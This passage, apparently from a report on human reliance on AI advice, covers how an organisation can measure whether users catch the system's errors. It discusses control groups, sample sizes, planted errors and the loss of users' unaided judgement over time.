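| 6 | without it | 90% | 70% | 70 |

Errors in the group with the pause fall from 100 to 70, but by the sixth month the pause no longer makes any difference. The organisation can see this only by comparing that group with users who don't have the pause, so it must keep some users without it for the whole period and count the people in each group who stop using the system.

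Reliably detecting the first month's difference between 50% and 65% takes about 170 known errors in each group, and more if the same users contribute many of them. If the system is wrong on 10% of cases, finding that many errors means checking about 1,700 random cases per group. Planting errors would reduce the number of cases to check. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar test when they gave people impossible suggestions after five days with a chatbot. An organisation could repeat such a test every few months with new material.

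The organisation should also test how well people work without the system. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news items more accurately with a chatbot's help, but over four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items alone right after using it. Their accuracy at the start of each session did not fall as much, so they seem to have partly recovered between sessions. Users whose own judgement declines will find it harder to recognise wrong advice, even if their trust in the system stays the same.
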